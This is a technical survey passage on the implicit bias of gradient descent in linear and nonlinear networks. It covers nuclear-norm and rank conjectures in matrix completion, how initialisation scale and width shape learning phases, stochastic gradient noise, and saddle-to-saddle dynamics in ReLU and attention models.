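The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, is the matrix counterpart of the $\ell_1$ norm. In 2017, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow on a full-width two-layer factorisation, started close enough to zero, ends at the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Finding the lowest-rank fit is NP-hard in general, but minimising the nuclear norm is a convex problem that provably finds it under restricted isometry. The conjecture was attractive because it would mean that gradient descent carries out this well-understood method without being programmed to do so.

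They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute. Such matrices share their eigenvectors, so from a start of $\alpha I$ the eigenvectors of $W$ stay fixed and only its eigenvalues change. In that basis the problem is diagonal, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the nuclear norm then reduces to the $\ell_1$ norm of the diagonal. If the matrices don't commute, the eigenvectors rotate during training and this argument no longer applies.

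Li and colleagues found a 4×4 completion problem that refutes the conjecture:

$$\begin{pmatrix}?&?&1&100\\ ?&?&100&?\\ 1&100&?&?\\ 100&?&?&?\end{pmatrix}$$

The model is $W=UU^\top$, so the nuclear norm is the sum of the diagonal. Any such matrix satisfies $w_{11}+w_{44}\ge2w_{14}=200$ and likewise $w_{22}+w_{33}\ge200$, so every fit has a nuclear norm of at least 400. Setting the diagonal entries to 100 and the other missing entries to 1 achieves this minimum, with nonzero eigenvalues 202 and 198. The rank-1 matrix $uu^\top$ with $u=(1,100,1,100)^\top$ also fits all the visible entries, but its nuclear norm is 20,002. Li and colleagues prove that if GLRL's first phase already fits the data, gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation ends at the same matrix. The first phase does fit the data here, so gradient flow ends at the rank-1 matrix, even though its nuclear norm is about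 50 times the minimum.

This settles the conjecture as stated, for the limit of vanishing initialisation, but gives little information about practical initialisation scales. The two largest eigenvalues of the first gradient are 100.5 and 99.5, so by the two-layer leakage formula, reducing leakage tenfold requires an initialisation about $10^{100}$ times smaller. In a milder version, with each 100 replaced by 3, the rank-1 fit has a nuclear norm of 20 against a minimum of 12. The eigenvalues are then 3.5 and 2.5, and the same reduction requires an initialisation about 3,500 times smaller.

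Experiments at ordinary scales are consistent with this. Arora and colleagues completed low-rank matrices from varying numbers of observed entries, using a two-layer network, a three-layer network and the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. When many entries were observed, all three methods came close to the true matrix. When few were observed, the networks, especially the deeper one, ended nearer to the true matrix than to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

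### The argument for rank

Razin and Cohen went further in 2020 and argued that no norm can explain the end point. Cohen and Razin give the proof for the 2×2 problem that served earlier as an example without a best rank-1 fit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}?&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the end-to-end matrix starts with a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive, so $w_{11}w_{22}>w_{12}w_{21}$ throughout. As the loss falls to zero, the right side approaches 1 and $w_{22}$ approaches 0, so the hidden entry $w_{11}$ and every norm of the matrix must grow without limit. When the loss, here a sixth of the summed squared errors, is $10^{-6}$, $w_{11}$ exceeds 406 in absolute value, while the second singular value is below 0.0025. By contrast, the matrix that fits the data exactly with $w_{11}=0$ has a nuclear norm of 2.

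The result holds for any depth of two or more layers. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) states that, on suitable matrix completion problems, the divergence occurs with probability at least ½ over the random initialisation, however small its scale. The ½ comes from the sign of the determinant at initialisation. If the determinant is negative, changing one observed entry from 1 to −1 produces the same divergence.

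The example is decisive evidence against the claim that training minimises a norm, but weaker evidence that it minimises rank. Every matrix that fits the data exactly has rank 2, so training moves towards a lower rank than any exact fit has.

Bai and colleagues found that the pattern of visible entries affects which description is correct. They trained two-layer models from small random starts on three nested problems, each with one more visible entry than the last:

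| Visible entries | Connected? | Lowest rank? | Lowest nuclear norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: 1, 2, ?; row 2: 3, ?, ?; row 3: ?, ?, 5 | No | No | No |
| Row 1: 1, 2, ?; row 2: 3, 4, ?; row 3: ?, ?, 5 | No, but each group is complete | No | Yes |
| Row 1: 1, 2, ?; row 2: 3, 4, ?; row 3: 6, ?, 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

They prove the middle case in general. If the visible entries form separate groups with no missing entries inside any group, and training from a vanishingly small initialisation converges to a fit, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm. Each group has its own weights, which end balanced because they start tiny, so half the sum of their squares equals the nuclear norm of the group's block. The nuclear norm of the whole matrix is at most the sum of these block norms, and no way of filling in the missing entries can bring it below that sum.

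Their theorem for minimum rank is much weaker because it assumes most of what one would want to prove, that training reaches an optimum at each rank before moving to the next. The evidence for connected patterns in general is therefore experimental. Shin and Yun, however, prove a small connected case at a finite scale, a 2×2 matrix with two visible entries in one column. If both entries are 1 and the second factor starts near zero, the squared misalignment of the first factor's rows is at most about 1.4 times the sum of that factor's squared starting weights.

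In ordinary regression with more input features than examples, the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries also has the lowest possible rank. Its rank equals that of the matrix of training outputs, and no fit can have a lower rank. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, 2023) shows that a two-layer linear network's end-to-end matrix converges to this fit at any initialisation scale if the first layer starts at a multiple of a matrix with orthonormal rows and the second starts at zero.

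The initialisation scale affects only how the final weights are divided between the layers. For a network with one output and a final weight vector of length 1, Varre and colleagues' formula gives the first layer one singular value of 1.005 and others of 0.14 when their scale parameter is 0.01. When the parameter is 1, the values are 1.55 and 1.41. The smaller scale makes the first layer nearly rank 1, but both networks make the same predictions.

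### Rank and test error at different starting scales

In matrix completion, the initialisation scale changes the predictions. Jacot and colleagues trained linear networks on a 30×30 matrix of rank 1 with 20% of its entries visible. These 180 entries are about three times the 59 numbers needed to specify such a matrix. They drew the initial weights with variance $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the width of the hidden layers, so a larger $\gamma$ gives smaller initial weights. At width 100, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=2$. They plotted the final rank and the test error against $\gamma$, averaged over seven random starts.

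For $\gamma$ below 1, the networks ended at almost full rank, and their test error was about the same as or worse than that of predicting zero everywhere. For $\gamma$ above 1, the test error approached zero. The transition was sharper in wider networks.

The lazy regime explains the poor results at large initialisation scales. In this regime, the end-to-end matrix changes almost as if gradient descent acted on its entries directly. A hidden entry has no gradient of its own, so it stays near its random starting value. The matrix therefore ends up close to full rank, and its hidden entries don't reflect the true values. With a small initialisation, fitting the visible entries also fills in the hidden ones, because both depend on the same weights.

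This experiment's results are favourable on all three questions, but it is an easy case because the true matrix had the lowest possible rank and enough entries were visible to identify it.

### A rank-2 result when rank 1 fits

Shrinking the start does not always lead to the lowest rank. In the earlier completion example, where only the diagonal entries 2 and 1 of a symmetric 2×2 matrix are visible, gradient flow merely rescales the rows $u_1$ and $u_2$ of $U$:

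$$\dot u_1=(2-\|u_1\|^2)\,u_1,\qquad \dot u_2=(1-\|u_2\|^2)\,u_2.$$

Their lengths approach $\sqrt2$ and 1, and the angle $\theta$ between them never changes, so the result is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&\sqrt2\cos\theta\\ \sqrt2\cos\theta&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det W=2\sin^2\theta.$$

The rank is 2 unless the rows start parallel. If they start 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 2.37 and 0.63. The starting scale doesn't appear in the formula, so reducing it doesn't bring the solution closer to rank 1. With two columns in $U$ and Gaussian starting weights, about a quarter of runs end with a second eigenvalue below 0.1, at every scale. Adding columns typically makes the second eigenvalue larger, because random rows with many entries are nearly perpendicular. With 100 columns, it is typically about 0.98.

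But rank-1 fits exist, with $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ in the hidden entry. The nuclear norm is the same for all these matrices, since their diagonals all sum to 3. In this problem, the nuclear norm conjecture is true but doesn't predict which fit training reaches, and training doesn't minimise rank.

The greedy theory fails here because, as explained earlier, its first stopping point, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0, is not a local minimiser among rank-1 matrices. The direction of escape therefore depends on the start. Near the saddle, we can rotate the columns of $U$ so that its first row is $(\sqrt2,0)$, and call the small second row $(c_1,c_2)$. Both entries of the second row grow at the same rate. The hidden entry of $W$ is $\sqrt2\,c_1$, while the visible error shrinks only by $c_1^2+c_2^2$. Unless $c_1=0$, the matrix therefore first moves away from the saddle mainly in its hidden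 entry, and positive alignment with the next greedy direction fails too. In a problem where the saddle is a strict local minimiser at its rank, the data would suppress this movement. A start of $\alpha I$ has $c_1=0$, and from there training does follow GLRL, but it ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, which also has rank 2.

With three or more layers, the shared middle weights usually let gradient descent reach a low-rank solution where a two-layer model fails. Shin and Yun trained models to complete random rank-1 2×2 matrices from their diagonal entries, running 300 trials for each setting. The deeper models approached rank 1 as the starting scale fell, while the two-layer models kept a higher effective rank at every scale. A rank-1 result may still be the wrong matrix, because the diagonal doesn't determine the signs of the hidden entries.

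### A rank-1 result when the truth has rank 2

The opposite failure occurs when the true matrix is less simple than the data require. Let the truth be

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and hide the lower right entry. The first negative gradient has a zero in that place, and its eigenvalues are 2.41 and −0.41. Only one direction grows from a small start, while the other shrinks. The growing column $(x,y)$ settles where $x^2=2$ and $xy=1$, so $y^2=0.5$ and training ends at

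$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss is zero and no second phase begins. The result has the lowest rank that fits, 1, and the smallest nuclear norm, 2.5, because a matrix of the form $UU^\top$ with these visible entries must have a hidden entry of at least 0.5. The hidden entry is still wrong by 1.5, and a smaller initialisation only brings it closer to 0.5. Minimising rank and minimising nuclear norm both give this answer, so choosing between them would not help. The learned matrix and the true one fit the visible entries equally well, and only a measurement that involves the hidden entry can distinguish them.

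## What blurs the phases in wide networks and under stochastic training?

In a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, components with targets 2 and 1 rise one after the other when the weights start around 0.01. With 10,000 hidden units and the same initial weights, they rise almost together. Each entry of the end-to-end matrix is a sum over all hidden units, so a wider network responds more strongly to small changes in its weights. Whether an initialisation is small therefore depends on the network's width as well as on its weights. Unequal layer scales and targets with very many components blur the phases in the same way. Random batches mainly change how long the phases take.

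### Three regimes of width

Jacot and colleagues draw the initial weights of an $N$-layer linear network with variance $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the hidden-layer width. Their Theorem 1 gives the distances from this initialisation to the nearest global minimum and the nearest saddle as the width grows. It assumes that the set of matrices minimising the loss is non-empty, has measure zero and does not contain the zero matrix.

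| Exponent | Distance to a minimum | Distance to a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\frac1N\le\gamma<1$ | shrinks like $w^{-(1-\gamma)(N-1)/2}$ | grows like $w^{(1-\gamma)/2}$ |
| $\gamma=1$ | stays of order 1 | stays of order 1 |
| $\gamma>1$ | stays of order 1 | shrinks like $w^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$ |

Below $1-\frac1N$, the entries of the end-to-end matrix would grow without limit as the network gets wider.

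Setting the first and last layers to zero puts the network at a saddle. These layers contain a number of weights proportional to $w$, each of size about $w^{-\gamma/2}$, so the distance to this saddle is of order $w^{(1-\gamma)/2}$. For $\gamma<1$, moving the weights by a small distance changes the end-to-end matrix by about $w^{(1-\gamma)(N-1)/2}$ times that distance. A wide network can therefore fit the data while its weights hardly move, which is the lazy regime.

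In a four-layer network of width 10,000, setting $\gamma$ to 0.75, 1 and 2 gives initial weights of about 0.03, 0.01 and 0.0001. All three values are small, but at 0.03 the network starts close to a minimum (about 0.03 away, up to constants) and far from any saddle (about 3 away). At 0.0001 it starts about 0.01 from a saddle and a distance of order 1 from a minimum.

Jacot and colleagues compared the three regimes in four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten random starts each. In the lazy regime, the loss of the two wider networks fell at a steady exponential rate. At $\gamma=1$, even wide networks first approached a saddle, and the plateau there lasted equally long at widths 100 and 1,000. For $\gamma>1$, the plateaus became longer as the width grew. In their matrix-completion experiment, $\gamma=1$ also separated high from low final rank.

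The exponent describes a family of networks of growing width, not a single network. For example, weights of 0.01 correspond to $\gamma=2$ at width 100 and $\gamma=1$ at width 10,000. Predicting how much the phases of a given network overlap therefore requires a criterion that applies at finite width.

### A threshold for each singular value

Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, provide such a criterion for two-layer networks. Let each starting weight have variance $\nu$, and let $h=\nu w$. Under full observation, once a component is aligned with its target $\mu$, its singular value approximately follows

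$$\dot\sigma = 2\sqrt{\sigma^2+h^2}\;(\mu-\sigma).$$

With $h=0$, this is the logistic equation of the balanced two-layer model. A component whose singular value is far below $h$ is lazy and obeys $\dot\sigma\approx2h(\mu-\sigma)$, the equation of a one-layer model trained at a different speed. It becomes active when its singular value grows past $h$ and begins to speed up its own growth. For a general loss, the slope of the loss along the component replaces $\mu-\sigma$.

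The hidden layer explains where the threshold comes from. The first layer sends the right singular vector $v$ to the hidden vector $W_1v$, and the last layer responds to hidden vectors along $W_2^\top u$. The cosine of the angle between these two hidden vectors is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+h^2}}.$$

In a wide random network, a component's two weight vectors, one from each layer, are nearly perpendicular, so the weights can be sizeable while their product is close to zero. Either layer can change the product quickly by turning its vector towards the other. As the component grows, the two vectors become nearly parallel, and the component then behaves like one in a balanced network.

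For a $d\times d$ matrix, the starting singular values are of order $\nu\sqrt{wd}$, which is $\sqrt{d/w}$ times $h$, so every component starts lazy in a network much wider than $d$. While $\sigma$ is small, the equation gives $\sigma\approx h\sinh(2\mu t)$, which soon becomes $\tfrac h2e^{2\mu t}$. The component therefore grows as if it had started at $h/2$, even if the end-to-end matrix started much closer to zero. In a wide two-layer network, $h$ replaces the end-to-end initialisation scale in the earlier formulas for gaps and leakage.

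The next table shows solutions of the equation for targets 2 and 1, with weights starting at 0.01 and singular values starting near zero. Leakage is again measured when the larger component reaches 1.8.

| Width | Threshold $h$ | Larger is half-way | Smaller is half-way | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 2.64 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
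| 100,000 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.90 |

In the last row, both components cover 90% of the distance to their targets at the same time, as in a one-layer model. With 10,000 hidden units, the weights would have to start at 0.001 to produce the curves of the first row.

At width 1,000, adding a third component with target 0.05 would show both states in one network. The factor in front of $\mu-\sigma$ rises from 0.2 to 4 for the largest component, but only from 0.2 to 0.22 for the third, because the third component's size never reaches the threshold of 0.1. When the largest component reaches 1.8, the third has covered about a quarter of the distance to its target. Such a small component might be noise, which a lazy network would fit as quickly as the signal.

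Tu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with a rank-5 target hidden in noise. The five largest singular values grew faster as they crossed the threshold. Test error was lowest in the short period after these five had converged and before the others had grown. The approximate equation closely matched gradient descent, although its guaranteed relative error is of order $\sqrt{d/w}$, which is small only when the width $w$ is well above $d$.

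They also determine which scalings work as $d$ grows, for a target of fixed rank whose singular values are proportional to $d$. If $\nu w$ grows faster than $d$, the network is lazy throughout, and its error on the true matrix stays above a positive constant however long it trains. If $\nu w$ grows more slowly than $d$, the error is close to zero at some point in training. Moving further into the active regime lowers the error but lengthens training.

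The boundary depends on how $h$ compares with the largest target, so it varies with the task. A common default gives each weight a variance of about $1/w$, which makes $h$ about 1 at any width. Targets of 2 and 1 would then be learned almost together, while learning targets of 200 and 100 would follow the curves of the table's first row on a larger scale. For a full-rank random target, the largest singular value is of order $\sqrt d$, so Tu and colleagues expect the boundary at $\nu w\approx\sqrt d$.

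A small positive threshold $h$ can also help training without making the phases merge. In a balanced, aligned network, a component that starts with the wrong sign gets stuck at zero, which happens to half of the components if the signs are random. With $h>0$, the speed at zero is $2h\mu$, so the component passes through zero and continues to its target. The short lazy stage at the beginning also aligns the network with the task.

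### Layers that start at different scales

Unequal layers produce the same equation at any width. Let one aligned component have weights $a$ and $b$ in its two layers. Gradient flow preserves $a^2-b^2$, and the component's speed is $(a^2+b^2)(\mu-\sigma)$. Since

$$(a^2+b^2)^2=4\sigma^2+(a^2-b^2)^2,$$

the speed is again $2\sqrt{\sigma^2+h^2}\,(\mu-\sigma)$, now with $h=\tfrac12|a^2-b^2|$.

Two networks can therefore start from the same end-to-end matrix and separate the phases very differently. Suppose every component starts at $10^{-6}$ and the targets are 2 and 1. If both weights are 0.001, the leakage is 0.004. If one weight is 1 and the other is $10^{-6}$, then $h=0.5$ and the leakage is 0.73. Shrinking only one layer makes the end-to-end matrix smaller, but $h$ goes to zero only if both layers shrink.

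Martin and colleagues initialise only the second layer at zero, which is an extreme case because the end-to-end matrix is then exactly zero. The imbalance between the layers is $2\rho$ times the identity, so their initialisation scale $\rho$ is the threshold $h$. They solve this case with a closed-form solution that Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) and Dominé and colleagues (2025) had extended from balanced initialisations to those with this form of imbalance. The phases separate as $\rho\to0$ because the imbalance vanishes along with the weights.

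*Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for a minimal model of the transition between lazy training and feature learning. It finds that rapid feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers that learn at similar speeds, but that in nonlinear networks an unbalanced initialisation can accelerate feature learning by making the earlier layers learn faster. In its experiments, such initialisations reduced the number of samples needed to learn hierarchical data. In modular arithmetic, they also shortened the time to grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a model has fitted its training data. The rule that balance sharpens the phases can therefore be relied on only for linear models.

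### Very many components

Even a perfectly balanced network cannot separate an unlimited number of components. In the model of Martin and colleagues, the loss becomes a staircase with one step per component if the dimension $d$ is fixed and $\rho$ shrinks. In their simulations with 24 and 96 inputs, the steps sharpened as $\rho$ fell. If $d$ and the number of target components go to infinity first, the steps merge into the smooth front described earlier.

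The network has learned every component behind this front, and the remaining loss is the sum of the squares of the targets that the front has not yet reached. For targets spread evenly between 1 and 2, a fraction $(x^3-1)/7$ of the initial loss remains when the front is at $x$. When the network has learned half of the components, at $x=1.5$, 34% of the initial loss remains.

As $d$ grows, targets in the same range lie closer together, so $\rho$ would have to shrink exponentially in $d$ to keep single components distinct. In simulations with 500 inputs, Martin and colleagues reduced $\rho$ to as little as $10^{-40}$, and the singular values still followed the predicted smooth front.

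Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a different limit. They consider the two-layer diagonal networks of the earlier sections, whose individual weights all start at $\alpha$. The numbers of samples and features grow together at a fixed ratio $\delta$. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, replaces the many interacting weights with one random process that describes a typical weight. With unlimited data, a feature weight $\beta$ with target $\beta^*$ follows

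$$\dot\beta=\sqrt{\beta^2+\alpha^4e^{-2\lambda t}}\;(\beta^*-\beta)-\lambda\beta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, this is the equation of Tu and colleagues with threshold $\alpha^2$, apart from the unit of time.

For small $\alpha$, training begins with a search phase of fixed length, in which the loss barely changes but the weights start to grow at different rates. A weight becomes visible at about time

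$$\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{|\beta^*|-\lambda}$$

and then converges in a time that does not depend on $\alpha$. Weights with $|\beta^*|<\lambda$ never grow. Shrinking $\alpha$ therefore separates groups of features whose targets differ by a fixed amount, even in very high dimension. Features with equal targets rise together, and a continuous range of targets would give a continuous range of activation times.

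Finite data create such a range even when the true weights take only two values. As in the earlier regression with noisy labels, chance correlations add noise to the initial growth rates. The variance of this noise is here the sum of the mean squared true weight and the label-noise variance, divided by $\delta$. Suppose a tenth of the true weights are 1, the rest are 0, and the labels are exact. With one sample for every two features, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, and almost a third of the features whose initial growth rate exceeds 1 (without weight decay) are irrelevant. With ten samples per feature, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the relevant features form a clear group. Distinct phases in this limit thus need a small $\alpha$, well-separated targets and many samples per feature.

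With large initialisation and weight decay, the network first fits the data in the lazy regime while weight decay steadily lowers the threshold $\alpha^2e^{-\lambda t}$. At about time $2\ln(\alpha)/\lambda$, the threshold has fallen to the size of the weights, and the network moves to a sparse solution. This time is the same for all features, so they go through one transition together instead of a sequence of separate ones. Nishiyama and Imaizumi identify this shared transition with grokking.

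Their analysis of these timescales is heuristic, and they prove the underlying equations only for a slightly modified network. But in simulations with 200 features, the loss curves for different small $\alpha$ lined up once time was divided by $\ln(1/\alpha)$. They also find that when there are fewer samples than features and no weight decay, a smaller $\alpha$ gives better predictions for sparse targets but slows training even after the plateaus, during the final approach to the solution. The same trend appeared on gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features.

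### Random batches

All these results use the full gradient. In practice, networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model the batch noise as continuous random motion. They assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, fresh samples for every batch, and weights that stay balanced and aligned with the target. Each component of an $N$-layer network then follows

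$$d\sigma=N\sigma^{2-2/N}(\mu-\sigma)\,dt+\sqrt{D}\,dB,$$

$$D=\frac{\eta}{b}\,N^2\big(2(\mu-\sigma)^2+s^2\big)\,\sigma^{4-4/N},$$

plus a small drift proportional to $\eta/b$. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ the batch size, $s$ the standard deviation of the label noise, and $B$ a standard random walk in continuous time. The drift formula in the paper cannot be right as printed. With two layers it is nonzero when all weights are zero, although every sample's gradient vanishes there.

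The formula for $D$ helps explain why batch noise does not change the order in which components are learned. The noise has a power of $\sigma$ as a factor, so it is tiny while a component is near zero and cannot make it grow early. Without label noise, it also vanishes once the component reaches its target. It is strongest in between, at half the target with two layers and at 60% with four. Corlouer and colleagues observed these peaks in training and found that their height was proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size.

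In a six-layer network with five target components, SGD learned the components in descending order, with plateaus between them, as full gradient descent did. The transitions took longer. This slowdown is an experimental finding, and the equation does not explain it. For an isolated two-layer component near zero, the noise lowers the average growth rate of $\ln\sigma$ from $2\mu$ to

$$2\mu-\frac{\eta}{b}(2\mu^2+s^2).$$

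With the paper's default step size of 0.005, batches of one example, $\mu=1$ and no label noise, the reduction is half a per cent. Yet in one comparison SGD took 200 units of time to learn all components, while a simulation of the noise model took 30. The model therefore predicts the order in which components are learned more reliably than the timing.

Corlouer and colleagues also tested the two assumptions about the weights, using networks with 12 inputs and targets of 1, 0.7 and 0.4:

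- **Alignment** held for most of training. A few entries that mix two components peaked while the network was learning one of them. The largest such peak linked the first two components, which overlapped in time.
- **Balance** held approximately if they imposed it at the start. From ordinary Gaussian weights, the imbalance became smaller relative to the growing weights but changed little in absolute terms, and these networks never became as balanced as those that started balanced.

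Label noise keeps a component fluctuating after it reaches its target, with a variance of about $\frac{\eta N}{2b}s^2\mu^{2-2/N}$. For two layers, $\mu=1$, a label-noise variance of 0.1 and the default settings, the standard deviation is 0.02. This is too small to hide a component of ordinary size but could hide leakage of a few hundredths.

SGD can still change where training ends. Nishiyama and Imaizumi cite earlier work which found that slower stochastic training leads to sparser solutions in diagonal networks. The results of Corlouer and colleagues mainly concern fully observed problems with a single correct answer, where noise can affect the outcome less.

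Repeated batches from a fixed dataset need two corrections, which their appendix sketches. If SGD draws each batch without replacement from $n$ examples, the factor $1/b$ in the noise becomes

$$\frac{n-b}{b(n-1)}.$$

With 1,000 examples and batches of 10, this hardly differs from $1/b$. With 100 examples and batches of 50, it halves the noise variance. With the whole dataset in every batch, the noise disappears. The other correction is that the average gradient now comes from the dataset instead of the whole population, which introduces a sampling error. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce the batch noise but not this error.

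## Do nonlinear networks and transformers learn in the same phases?

Many nonlinear networks learn in phases when their weights start near zero, and small transformers can do so even from ordinary starting weights. But the kind of component learned in each phase depends on the architecture, and in some architectures the random starting weights, not the data, separate the phases. There are also fewer proofs than for linear networks, so more of the evidence comes from simulations.

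### Units that behave as one

The most general account comes from Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They write one layer of a network as a sum over units,

$$f(x)=\sum_i \phi(x;u_i)\,v_i,$$

where $u_i$ holds a unit's incoming weights and $v_i$ its outgoing ones. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across the input) or an attention head (the part of a transformer that collects information from other positions in the text).

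Wide networks of this form contain narrower ones. Any point where the gradient of a narrow network is zero reappears in every wider network, usually as a saddle. A wide network also acts like a narrow one on certain sets of weights. These sets are invariant manifolds, meaning that gradient flow that starts on one never leaves it.

ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, give a simple example. Suppose one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and another's are both 2. For an input $z$, their combined output is $\text{ReLU}(z)+2\,\text{ReLU}(2z)=5\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, which a single neuron could produce. The second neuron's gradients are exactly twice the first's, so the weights keep their 2:1 ratio during training and a single neuron could always replace the pair.

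Learning in phases starts near the saddle at zero. If one component outgrows the rest, the weights move close to the manifold on which the network has one effective unit. They follow it to a stationary point of the one-unit network, which is a saddle of the full network, and the loss stays flat there. When another component grows, the weights switch to the manifold for two effective units, and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and manifolds exist for every architecture of this form. Their evidence that training moves between them comes from simulations and a heuristic argument for two-layer networks.

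| Architecture | What a phase adds | What separates the phases | Weights at a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One rank | Data | Low rank, shared by all units |
| Linear convolutional | One kernel | Data | Low rank, shared by all kernels |
| ReLU | One kink, where the function's slope changes | Data (conjectured) | Groups of proportional neurons |
| Quadratic | One neuron | Initialisation | A few large neurons, the rest near zero |
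| Linear attention | One head | Initialisation | A few large heads, the rest near zero |

(Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into proportions that add up to 1.)

Some networks don't fit this scheme. The tanh function is nearly linear around zero, so a tanh network also develops rank-one weights early in training. But $\tanh(2z)$ is not $2\tanh(z)$, so two neurons with proportional weights aren't equivalent to a single neuron, and the rank-one weights don't lead the network to a one-unit saddle. Other networks, such as linear networks with a single output, need only one unit to fit any function they can represent, so they have no intermediate saddles.

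### Phases from the data and phases from the start

When the weights are near zero, their growth law depends on how the incoming weights enter $\phi$. If they enter linearly, every unit follows the same linear equation. This gives the power iteration described earlier, with growth rates set by the singular values of the input-output correlation, so the data determine the gap between phases. The weights end up with low rank because all units turn towards the same few directions.

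In quadratic networks and linear attention, the incoming weights enter as a product of two. A unit's output then multiplies three weights together, as in a three-layer diagonal network, and larger units grow disproportionately fast. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation $\dot v=v^2$, whose solution is

$$v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}.$$

If two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.083. If both start ten times smaller, the second is at only 0.009 when the first reaches 1. Under the linear law, the second would have stayed at 90% of the first. Here, a small random difference at initialisation is enough to separate the phases. The weights become sparse because a few units grow large while the rest stay near zero, which should make such networks easier to prune.

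### Changing the number and length of plateaus

Zhang and colleagues tested predictions based on this distinction in simulations. They trained linear networks and linear attention models on tasks with three components whose strengths were proportional to $n^{-\kappa}$ for $n=1,2,3$. The normalised strengths are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 when $\kappa=1$, and equal when $\kappa=0$.

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
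|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Strengths closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal strengths | Only the plateau at the start remains | Later plateaus are shorter but remain |

The simulations matched all these predictions. The case where all three components have equal strength is the most informative, because the data then cannot cause any gaps between learning steps. The linear network learns all three components in one step, while the attention model still learns its heads one after another.

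Adding heads speeds up learning but also brings the phases closer together, because of how the largest random starting values change with the number of heads. Among ten Gaussian starting values with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest two average about 0.015 and 0.010. Under $\dot v=v^2$, units with these values take off at about times 65 and 100. Among 100 starting values, the largest two average about 0.025 and 0.021, and the times are about 40 and 47. In linear networks, as the previous section explained, width has little effect only as long as the weights are small enough for that width.

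Zhang and colleagues also started a linear network from large low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. This start is far from every saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell exponentially from the start, then went through plateaus and sudden drops. When the large weights already had the rank that the task required, the loss only fell exponentially, but the network still ended with low-rank weights. An exponential loss curve is therefore not enough to show that a network is in the lazy regime. Zhang and colleagues conjecture from these results that the distance between the starting weights and the nearest manifold of low effective width determines how strongly a network learns features.

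Real data gave a rougher version of the same behaviour when two-layer linear and ReLU networks, with 1,000 hidden neurons and starting weights around $10^{-6}$, were trained to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. The loss dropped twice, each time as another singular value of the first layer grew, and the third singular value stayed near zero. In the linear theory, the singular value that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for the harder pair 3 and 5, so the plateau should be longer for 3 and 5, and it was. A linear network with two outputs can't have more than two such phases, so the experiment tests the timing better than the number of steps.

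Nobody has worked out how close to a manifold the weights must be to reach its saddle before they drift away. Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. In diagonal networks it does not always do so. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, progress during the first phase determined which feature was learned second.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

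*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* studies how the weights of ReLU networks of any depth escape from the origin. Near the origin, the change in the loss is proportional to the $L$-th power of the size of the weights, where $L$ is the number of layers. If the initial weights are small enough, the direction of the weight vector therefore settles while its length is still tiny. The optimal escape direction is the one along which the loss falls fastest for a given length.

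Along this direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. For layer $\ell$, counted from the input, the main theorem bounds the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ge2}s_i^2(W_\ell)}{\sum_{i\ge1}s_i^2(W_\ell)}\;\le\;\frac{8c}{\sqrt\ell-c}\qquad\text{for }\ell>c^2.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the data and the escape speed. It does not grow with the total number of layers, because extra layers never reduce the optimal speed. The same bound applies to the layer's activations and to the relative change the ReLU makes to them, so deep layers are also nearly linear.

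The proof first shows that many layers must have nearly rank-one activations, since the network could not otherwise escape so fast. Once one layer's activations are nearly rank one, those of all later layers must be too, so the low-rank layers are at the output end.

The bound is far too loose for practical depths. It has no effect until it falls below 1, which happens only when $\ell$ exceeds $81c^2$. With $c=1$, that means layer 82, and a guarantee of 10% requires more than 6,500 layers. The evidence for ordinary networks comes from an experiment with a six-layer network on MNIST. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training.

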